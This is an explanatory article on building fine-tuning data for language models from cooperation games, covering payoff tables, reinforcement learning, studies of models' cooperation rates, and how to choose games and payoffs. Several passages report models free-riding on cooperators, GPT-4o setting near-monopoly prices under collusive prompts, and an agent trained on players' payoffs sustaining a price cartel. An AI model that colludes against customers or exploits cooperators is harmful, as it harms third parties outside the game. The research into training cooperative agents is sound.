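# Using small cooperation games to make fine-tuning data for language models

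## From a payoff table to a training example

In a cooperation game, two or more players each choose a move and receive points that depend on everyone's choices. Economists and psychologists have used such games for about half a century to study how people act when their interests partly conflict. Researchers now also use them to fine-tune large language models. A model plays the game many times, or trains on worked examples of it, which makes it more likely to cooperate. The researchers hope it will also cooperate outside the game, for instance when AI agents with different owners have to share a resource or keep an agreement.

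### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of moves. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the payoffs below to train a small language model. The first number in each cell is Player A's payoff and the second is Player B's.

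| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four payoffs has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator (4). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0). Any table with T > R > P > S poses the same problem.

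Player A can choose a move without predicting B's. If B cooperates, A earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one more point either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players reason this way, they both defect and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

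Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 points to 4 by defecting. Neither are the two cells where only one player cooperates, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. The equilibrium has the lowest total in the table, 2 points against 6 for mutual cooperation. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all act selfishly, is called a social dilemma.

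### What repetition changes

In an iterated game, the same two players meet again, and a defection now can lower a player's payoffs later. How much that loss matters depends on the weight the player gives to future rounds, which we write as δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A point in the next round counts as δ points now, a point in the round after that counts as δ², and so on. δ can also represent the chance that there will be another round.

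Suppose B never forgives: B cooperates until A defects once, and then defects for ever. If A always cooperates, the stream of payoffs is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If A defects, A gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

In symbols, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Defecting gains A one extra point once and loses two points in every later round, so a player needs only modest patience to prefer cooperating. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is far more forgiving, but it gives the same threshold of one third with these payoffs. The two thresholds can differ in other payoff tables.

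Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. Mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate. If the players are patient, many other patterns of play are also stable. The theory therefore doesn't determine the right behaviour, and anyone who trains a model on the repeated game has to choose it.

In theory, the argument fails if both players know which round is last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so both defect as they would in a single game. Since round nine then can't affect round ten, they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not reliably play this way. In an early trial at RAND, Armen Alchian and John Williams played a hundred rounds and often cooperated. The last round still matters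 when designing a game for training. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a ten-round team version of the prisoner's dilemma and multiplied the final round's payoffs by ten, so the temptation to defect was largest when nobody could retaliate.

### One round written as text

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the table has to become a prompt. Tennant and colleagues wrote a prompt that fits in a short paragraph. They tell the model that it is playing a game with another agent, give it the payoff table in rows and columns, and report both players' actions and points from the previous round. They then ask which action the model would take to achieve the highest possible score, and require it to answer with only the name of an action.

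The actions are called "action1" and "action2". The researchers left out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted the model to work from the numbers, not recall what it had read about a famous puzzle. They also repeated a baseline run with the two names swapped, to check that the order of the labels did not explain the result, and found the same overall course of learning. The request for the highest score is a stranger choice for training meant to produce cooperation, since a model rewarded for cooperating under that wording may partly be learning to disregard an instruction.

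Suppose the model defected last time against a cooperator and earned 4 points to the other's 0. A tit-for-tat opponent will now defect. If the model answers "action1" (cooperate), it gets 0 and the opponent gets 4. If it answers "action2" (defect), each gets 1. A program reads the answer and looks up the score. The model loses 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted names, which teaches it to keep to the format.

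Each round produces a short record of a prompt, a move and a score. Some researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before the move, which lengthens the record and changes what a model can learn from it. Training can use the record as an answer for the model to copy or as an attempt for it to improve on.

### An answer to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on examples, each a prompt paired with the answer the trainers want. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program checks the probability the model assigned to each token of the wanted answer, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those tokens somewhat more probable. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability.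 If the model gives the wanted move a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to about 0.11.

A minimal example for the game above would pair the prompt with "action1". A fuller one, for a round that follows mutual cooperation, might read: "We both earned 3 points last time. If I switch I gain one point now and probably lose two in each round after that, so I choose action1." The model learns to reproduce the whole answer, most of which is reasoning, so two examples with the same move can teach different things. This one teaches the model to cooperate because the other player may retaliate. Another could justify the same move by the players' combined total of 6 points, a reason that still holds in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate.

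*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes training examples that each pair a set of payoffs with the move that a stated preference implies and a written rationale for that move. A few hundred of these examples were enough to shift the measured preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hsing and colleagues took their examples from a larger model's play and kept only those in which the reasoning appealed to the welfare of both teams.

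### An attempt to score

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer instead of being given one. A program scores the answer, and an algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards the answers that score highest. Tennant and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm for this. They added a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from their starting values. Without this penalty, a model can get better at picking the rewarded move while losing the ability to write coherent sentences.

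What the model learns depends on what the program scores. The game's payoff is a poor score if the aim is cooperation. When a move earns only the points from its own round, the learner is like a player whose δ is zero, so the single-round argument holds and defection earns the most. That may be why the model learned to defect when Tennant and colleagues scored it with the game's own payoffs. Its opponent was tit-for-tat, against which steady cooperation earns more for any δ above one third. In other runs, they replaced the payoff with a score that encodes a moral rule.

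Imitation requires someone who knows a good answer in advance, while scoring requires only a way to recognise one. But scoring can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives, so a model that never cooperates is never rewarded for cooperating. Developers may therefore begin with seed data, a fairly small first set of examples that teaches the model a behaviour later training can build on. For example, they could start with a few hundred worked rounds and then use reinforcement learning.

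Besides seed data, which is a file of examples, the literature uses the word "seed" in two unrelated ways. In the work of Hsing and colleagues, a seed agent is a model that the researchers have already trained to cooperate and then place among untrained models to influence them. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Tennant and colleagues report averages over five random seeds, which means they ran the same training five times with different chance events.

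Training by imitation or by scoring does not have to change the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights. These form pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair adjusts one of the model's large matrices. Tennant and colleagues trained about 5% as many weights as their model contains, which helped the work fit on a single graphics processor.

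### Why train on games at all

The standard way to give a model values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions become the reward used to train the first model. Tennant and colleagues object that collecting the comparisons is expensive and that the raters may not represent anyone in particular. Their main complaint is that nobody writes the values down, so nobody can inspect them before the model is in use.

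A game reverses this, because whoever sets up the training has to state which moves earn a reward, in a formula that a critic can read and dispute. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about words such as "fairness", whose use varies with the evaluator and the context. A formula for a player's preferences determines which move is right in any payoff table, including tables not used in training. It also allows comparison with people, since experimenters have decades of records of human subjects playing the same games. The authors claim only that this makes the choice of values legible, not that any one formula is the true morality.

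The payoffs are also exact, so two programs will always give the same move the same score, and it is easy to run many games. Tennant and colleagues' main runs against tit-for-tat consisted of 1,000 episodes of five moves each, or 5,000 scored moves, with no human ratings. Hsing and colleagues simulated 10,000 games. Researchers can create a new situation by changing a single payoff, then check whether the model's move changes when it should.

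A payoff table makes the reward precise, but someone has to supply it. Tennant and colleagues concede that their method needs a specified reward for each environment, while human raters can judge an answer on any subject that people can put into words. Few real disputes have payoffs that people agree on. Specifying the reward also doesn't determine what a model learns from it, because several different habits can earn the same score in the same game.

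### The doubt about a move in a table

A model that picks "action1" in a grid of numbers may have learned that "action1" is the answer to similar prompts, and nothing about how to treat others.

Even models that nobody has trained on games may respond to the names of the moves. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which copies of a model played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The experimenters changed the prompt step by step, removing a hint that stated the equilibrium, making the description neutral and rescaling the payoffs. The larger models still cooperated at or near 100%. When the experimenters then renamed the moves from Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square, all four models switched to erratic mixed play. There were at most six runs per model for each version of the prompt, but the pattern suggests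 that the models had been responding to a word. If so, a trainer who used their cooperative moves as examples would be collecting responses to that word. Neutral labels, such as those of Tennant and colleagues, remove this shortcut, but the model can still attach a new habit to the new labels.

The model may also learn the wrong general lesson from the game. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, discusses an online poll in which everybody presses one of two buttons. If most people press blue, everybody lives; if most press red, only those who pressed red live. Red weakly dominates blue because, leaving aside an exact tie, it is never worse for the person pressing it and sometimes better. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red and cited the dominance argument. Agarwal warns that small changes of wording shift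 the answers, so the comparison is suggestive at most. He worries about a model that can find the dominant move but fails to consider whether the other players' choices are independent of its own. Training on payoff tables could plausibly produce such a model, particularly if the examples spell out the arithmetic but omit the reasons for setting it aside.

Experiments are needed to find out whether a habit trained with these games carries over to other tasks. Chen and colleagues, for example, report changes on some tests very unlike the games and no changes on others.

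### Training on many games instead of one

Some developers conclude that the games are too few and too small. In *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, Emmett Shear of Softmax, a company that works on how AI agents come to share goals, argues that current models are bad at inferring what others want and at predicting how others will interpret the models' behaviour, which makes them poor team members. He proposes putting AI agents into simulations where they earn points by cooperating and competing with one another, across every possible game-theoretic situation, including ones where teams form and break up and the rules change. Developers would fine-tune the result for a particular use only after this training.

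Shear argues from the history of language models. For a long time, he says, developers tried to train models only on the task they cared about, and failed because they could not separate the language the task needed from the rest of language. Training on language as a whole worked. He expects social skill to be similarly hard to separate into parts. If he is right, a few hundred examples from one payoff table are too narrow to teach a model much social skill.

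Tennant and colleagues offer a possible answer, although they were not replying to him. A language model trained on a large share of what people have written already has some grasp of how social situations go. Fine-tuning on a game might adjust a general notion the model already has, such as a norm against betraying a cooperator, so the model would not have to learn that notion from the game alone. Agarwal, who also writes for Softmax, doubts that training on text is enough. He observes that models had been trained on a great deal of computer code, but their programming became much more robust once developers trained them in environments that ran the code and returned a result. He proposes an equivalent for social life, called "reinforcement learning from social evolution", in which reputation, bargaining and the repair of trust have real consequences for the agents.

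So far this is mostly a plan. Softmax's *Align to flourish* describes reinforcement learning with many agents in simple game-like worlds. The first goal is agents that can learn to align with each other in small groups. Larger groups, and eventually groups that include people, would come later. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes the company's suite of team games for evaluating agents. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random and tests which agents make their teams do better than expected.

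## Deciding which cooperative behaviour to teach

A trainer has to measure how the model already plays before choosing what to teach. Some models cooperate so often that more examples of cooperation would change little, while others do it so rarely that there would be almost no cooperation to reward in reinforcement learning.

Here, "untrained" means not trained on games. An untrained model has still been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this may affect how it plays. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one from before post-training and one from after, on how well they predicted people's decisions. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games of several rounds, but the later version usually did better on one-shot games.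 Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pulls a model towards conduct people approve of and away from the retaliation that builds up over repeated play. They tested predictions about people, not the models' own moves, so this is only indirect evidence that models bring habits to a game.

### GPT-4o before any game training

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) measured those habits directly in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran 50 sessions, each with 18 scenarios covering three games with six sets of payoffs each. Every scenario was a separate conversation, so the model had no memory of the others. The instructions closely followed those of an earlier experiment with 112 people, which gives a human baseline for each scenario.

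One of the games was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. As first player, GPT-4o cooperated in 97% of games, compared with 30% for people. As second player, it cooperated 98% of the time after the first player cooperated, compared with 31% for people, but only 2% of the time after the first player defected. This difference depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the exact wording that the human subjects had read, it kept cooperating even after the first player defected.

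GPT-4o also barely responded to the payoffs. In a table where defecting on a cooperator gained a player 45 points, people cooperated as first movers 18% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. In a table where it gained only 5 points, the rates were 43% and 98%. Raising the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference. GPT-4o predicted that only 53% of other first movers would cooperate, well below its own rate. Lu and colleagues suspect that it follows a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. If they are right, examples that simply show more cooperation would not teach GPT-4o why it should cooperate more in one table than in another.

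The same team gave the same tasks to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that reason at length before answering. Both almost never cooperated, except in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In that game, both models usually accepted.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Several researchers have found a similar gap in the public goods game. Each player has some points and can keep them or put them into a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players share a pot that doubles. Each point contributed returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point while the group gains one. A player who keeps their points and still takes a share of the pot is free-riding.

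Li and Shirado first varied how much GPT-4o reasoned. It contributed in 96% of 100 trials with no intermediate steps and in 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by 58%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so some of the effect may come from the particular steps it wrote rather than from reasoning itself.

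They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning from four developers. These are the numbers of cooperative moves in 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, from their 2025 paper:

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

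Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude almost always did with it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game between January and March 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In every round they could join either a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another, or a group without sanctions. Contributing 5 tokens or fewer counted as free-riding. By that measure, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and four non-reasoning models never did. Reasoning models again varied widely. On its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode either, though it settled at contributing around half its tokens. On its high setting it free-rode 30% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time, but each of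 these two figures comes from a single run.

By 2026 the contrast between models with and without reasoning had weakened, because newer models without reasoning could defect just as consistently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected, and Gemini did so with its reasoning on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in roughly 80% of public goods games. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points, so they defected partly because they were following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately left out any such goal, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that it is worth measuring a baseline both with and without a stated goal.

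### The 2026 comparisons between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions weren't consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A trainer who switches to a newer base model therefore can't assume that it cooperates at the same rate as the old one.

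These averages are hard to compare across models. Most of the small models played both each other and fixed programs, whereas the nine frontier models played only fixed programs, once per condition. A model that answers defection with defection will also have a lower average if it meets more defectors. Affonso's cooperation rates for each model, split by the other player's last move, are more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash had rates of 83.6% and 0.3%. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever the other player had done (2.1% and 1.0%).

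These rates do not carry over from one test to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot games, but in Affonso's repeated games it cooperated only 12.5% of the time after the other player had just cooperated. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, more than any other model, but in Affonso's games it cooperated 14.3% of the time after the other player cooperated and, oddly, 22.2% of the time after the other player defected. The games and prompts differ in too many ways to tell why the rates vary, so it makes sense to measure the baseline with the same prompt format that the training will use.

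*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise 120 units between them, which is 20 each if they share equally. Each player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know.

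When that probability was zero, so that paying protected nobody, four of the five models still paid: Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 units on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. The researchers then reworded the prompt neutrally and added that only the player's own cash mattered. Claude's payment dropped to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, but Grok still paid 36.7. Grok would rank first on a count of cooperative moves, although its groups ended with far less than they could have kept.

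### Five candidate targets

"Cooperate more" could mean at least five things. An unconditional cooperator always makes the cooperative move. A reciprocator cooperates with those who cooperate and stops when they stop, as in tit-for-tat. A player who maximises collective welfare picks whatever gives the highest combined score. An inequality-averse player gives up points to narrow the gap with the other player, whether it is behind or ahead. A Kantian player, as Lu and colleagues call it, acts as it would want everyone to act. They turn this principle and inequality aversion into a formula for choosing moves.

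The table compares them over ten rounds of the 3, 0, 4, 1 game from the previous section, against three fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, and a mixed opponent alternates, starting with cooperation. Each cell gives the player's points, then the opponent's.

| Player's behaviour | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against an alternator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 30, 30 | 0, 40 | 15, 35 |
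| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 9, 13 | 19, 23 |
| Inequality aversion | 30, 30 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Always defecting, for comparison | 40, 0 | 10, 10 | 25, 5 |

Tit-for-tat scores 0 to the defector's 4 in the first round, then earns 1 in each of the other nine. Against the alternator it is always one move late, so it cooperates when the alternator defects and defects when the alternator has gone back to cooperating. The inequality-averse row assumes that the player can see or correctly predict each of the other's moves, and that it dislikes being 4 points ahead enough to give up 1 point to avoid it. It cooperates with a cooperator because it prefers an equal 3, 3 to an unequal 4, 0, and it defects against a defector because 1, 1 is equal and gives it more than 0, 4 would.

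The other two candidates have no row because in this game they play like the unconditional cooperator. Switching from defection to cooperation raises the two players' total by 2 points whatever the opponent does, so a player who cares only about the total always cooperates. A player who picks the move that would be best if both made it also always cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A training set built from this one table therefore can't teach a model which of the three rules to follow.

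Other payoffs do separate them. If T rises from 4 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one defection against a cooperator now produces 7 points in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. A player who maximises the total should therefore defect on a cooperator. Someone choosing one move for everybody would still cooperate, and so would an unconditional cooperator. In the zero-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, an unconditional cooperator pays in, but a player who cares about collective welfare keeps the money, since the payment only destroys it.

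### Exploitation and retaliation

For most projects the main choice is between unconditional cooperation and reciprocity. Unconditional cooperation has advantages that its own scores don't show. Against each of the three opponents above, it produces a combined total at least as high as any other row. Against the defector, for example, it produces 40 points, while tit-for-tat produces 22. A trainer can also check it easily, because the right move never depends on the history. It can also help a group reach a shared target. In Huynh and colleagues' mixed games, groups of Qwen3-235B usually missed the target because nearly all of them stopped contributing in the last round. When Grok 4.20 replaced one of the six, most of those groups reached the target, because Grok contributed far more than its share.

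But Grok also earned less than whichever model it played with, and most of the other models paid less as the number of Grok players rose. When grouped with five Grok players, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its payment to 10.5 units. Li and Shirado saw a similar decline when they mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 20%. o1 earned more by free-riding, GPT-4o's cooperation declined, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. o1 became somewhat more cooperative when grouped with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset the decline. All-GPT-4o groups finished with 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups with 740.

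The table doesn't show this problem because its fixed opponents never learn. An opponent that does learn can get 40 points by defecting on an unconditional cooperator, compared with 30 by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it gets 13 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating, though it could get 31 by defecting only in the last round. Unconditional cooperation thus rewards the other player for becoming a defector, so the high totals in its row may not last.

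Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most. In one-shot games, this drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative of the six models, and left everyone slightly worse off. When the same two players met repeatedly, and so could respond to a defection, the switching instead raised average earnings from 0.59 to 0.99, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. This is probably the best argument for reciprocity, because reciprocity can survive when users drop agents that earn less.

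Reciprocity can also fail, because one mistake can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake in the first round. The other player retaliates in the second round, the first player retaliates in the third, and they take turns defecting for the rest of the game. Each ends with 20 points instead of 30. If each player instead defects permanently once the other has defected, they end with 12 each.

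Language models can be unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of ten rounds. GPT-4 never cooperated again. It may have been retaliating or exploiting a cooperative partner, since defecting also earned the most. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round. A training set could include similar information, in examples where a defection is an accident and the right answer is to forgive it.

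How much forgiveness is safe depends on the payoffs. Suppose a reciprocator overlooks a share *g* of defections, chosen at random. A player who always defects against it earns 4 points when it overlooks the last defection and 1 when it doesn't, or 1 + 3*g* on average. Steady cooperation earns 3, so constant defection earns less as long as *g* is below two thirds. Claude Opus 4.6 was far below that limit in Affonso's data, overlooking 4.5% of defections, or about one in 22, in games that mostly lasted ten rounds. A trainer could therefore make such a model much more forgiving without making constant defection against it earn more than cooperation.

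To reciprocate, a player also needs to know who cooperated and who defected. When Tewolde and colleagues gave players a new partner every round and showed them that partner's record, average earnings reached only 0.32 on the same scale, and adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered this to 0.23. In big groups, a player may see only how many others cooperated, so it can't withhold cooperation from a defector without also hurting the cooperators. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write selfish or public-spirited strategies for games of this kind, then simulated 512 users copying whoever earned more. In the larger groups, of 64 players, the selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

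Trainers need to decide separately how a model should play the last round, because two models can both reciprocate for nine rounds and then behave differently in the tenth. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from above 54% in round nine to zero. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the final round. A trainer who wants Claude's pattern has to include final rounds in the data, with reasons for cooperating that still apply when no rounds remain.

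Forgiving reciprocity looks like the better default for an agent that will deal repeatedly with strangers. Unconditional cooperation suits narrower roles, such as that of a seed agent whose owner accepts losses in the hope of changing how the rest of the group behaves.

### Whose welfare counts

All five targets leave out everyone except the players. Suppose the two players are shops, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high while "defecting" means cutting them. The shops still earn 3 points each if both keep prices high and 1 each if both cut them, but customers lose 3 points for every shop that keeps its price high, partly because some stop buying. If both shops cooperate, they gain 6 points and the customers lose 6, for a total of 0, compared with 2 if both shops defect.

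This is a price cartel, and an agent trained only on the shops' payoffs would learn to keep it going. Tit-for-tat would be especially harmful because it would punish a shop for lowering its price. The inequality-averse shop compares itself only with its rival, so it ignores the customers. Whether the Kantian rule helps depends on whether "everyone" includes customers. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o did set prices close to those of a monopoly when prompts implicitly encouraged collusion.

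Counting more people's welfare solves this only if the count includes everyone affected. Hsing and colleagues kept only examples that appealed to both teams' welfare. This rule guards against one team profiting at the other's expense, but it could not protect anyone outside the game. In the shop example, a trainer would have to add the customers' losses to the score. Each price cut then raises the total by 1 point whatever the other shop does, so the move labelled "defect" is the one to teach.

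## Choosing the game and setting its payoffs

A game can teach a disposition only if players with other dispositions would move differently in it. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an unconditional cooperator and a player who maximises collective welfare make the same moves, so a trainer who cares about the difference needs other payoffs or another game. Affonso tested models on 38 games. The table compares seven common types.

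| Game | What it rewards | What it punishes | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting once; cooperating together over many rounds | Cooperating with a defector | Selfish players from cooperators and, over several rounds, reciprocators from unconditional cooperators |
| Stag hunt | Joining a shared project that the other player also joins | Joining it alone | Trusting players from cautious ones |
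| Public goods | Keeping tokens while others contribute | Contributing alone | Free-riders from contributors |
| Common-pool resource | Taking a lot early; restraint by everyone over time | Restraint while others overuse the stock | Patient players from short-sighted ones |
| Trust | Investing with someone who shares | Investing with someone who keeps everything | Trust from trustworthiness |
| Ultimatum | Offers just good enough to accept | Offers that the other player rejects | Players who refuse unfair splits from players who want the highest total |
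| Bargaining over items | Trades that suit both sides | Failing to agree | Habitual equal splitting from a search for joint gains |

### Small changes that make a different game

A table is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, but the gaps between the payoffs also affect what a model learns from it. To sustain cooperation with an opponent who never forgives, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is one third in the 3, 0, 4, 1 table and one half in the version in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), where T is 5. It is five sevenths in *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), where R is 5, S is 2, T is 10 and P is 3.

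That last table has the same problem as the earlier example with T raised to 7. When one player defects on a cooperator, the two earn 12 points in total, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do better than a pair who always cooperated. To avoid this, 2R must be greater than T + S. The same check applies to team versions such as the Red-Black Game, which Hsing and colleagues used.

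If R is higher than T, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. There is one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. A player who chooses hare may therefore be willing to cooperate but doubt that the other player will.

The payoffs determine how sure a player must be that the other will hunt stag before it is worth doing the same. In *Cheap Talk*'s version, two stag hunters get 5 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If *p* is the chance that the other hunts stag, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff when 5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds one third. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) uses 5, 0, 4 and 2 for the same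 payoffs, which raises the threshold to two thirds. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal should hunt stag in the first version and hare in the second.

In chicken, also known as snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so the order is T > R > S > P. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Chicken matters to trainers partly because stories meant as prisoner's dilemmas often have chicken's payoffs instead.

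Some games without a dilemma, where the same move is best for the player and the group, are also worth including. Otherwise a model might learn to pick whichever move lowers its own payoff. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included 28 such games among its 1,535 stories about AI risks, as a sanity check. Each of the 15 models tested reached the best outcome in at least 96% of these games.

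### Public goods and shared stocks

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players starts with *e* tokens and contributes some number *c*. The experimenter multiplies the pot by *r* and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns *m* = *r*/N to every player. A player ends with

*e* − *c* + *m* × (total contributed by everyone).

In a public goods game with four players, each player starts with 10 tokens, and every token contributed to the pot pays 0.4 to each player. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If all contribute everything, the pot holds 40 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 40 = 16. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the pot holds 30 tokens and pays each player 12, so the three contributors end with 12 and the free-rider, who also kept 10, ends with 22. Whatever the others do, contributing a token lowers the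 contributor's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6.

The game is a social dilemma only if the return *m* is between 1/N (here 0.25) and 1. If *m* is above 1, players get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player contributes. At 1.2, for example, full contribution gives everyone 48 tokens, while a lone free-rider would get 10 + 36 = 46. Moves from such a game can't teach a model to give anything up. If *m* is below 1/N, players lose tokens even when everyone contributes. At 0.2, four full contributors end with 8 tokens each, fewer than the 10 they started with.

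Within that range, the return determines how much a player gives up by cooperating. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three players each choose between contributing 10 tokens and contributing none, and multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9. A contributor gives up about 6.3 tokens when the multiplier is 1.1, 3.3 when it is 2, and 0.3 when it is 2.9. A contribution at 2.9 is therefore only weak evidence that a model will sacrifice anything.

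Trainers should also check whether winnings carry over between rounds. In Hu, Jiang and colleagues' *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten players started with 10 tokens each, the pot tripled, and each player's winnings became their stake for the next round. If everyone always contributed everything, each would have 590,490 tokens after ten rounds. Because the stakes can grow this much, rewarding a model for its final wealth would mostly reward its last few moves.

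Public goods games have one more attraction for trainers: in one experiment, training on them transferred, while training on pairwise games did not.

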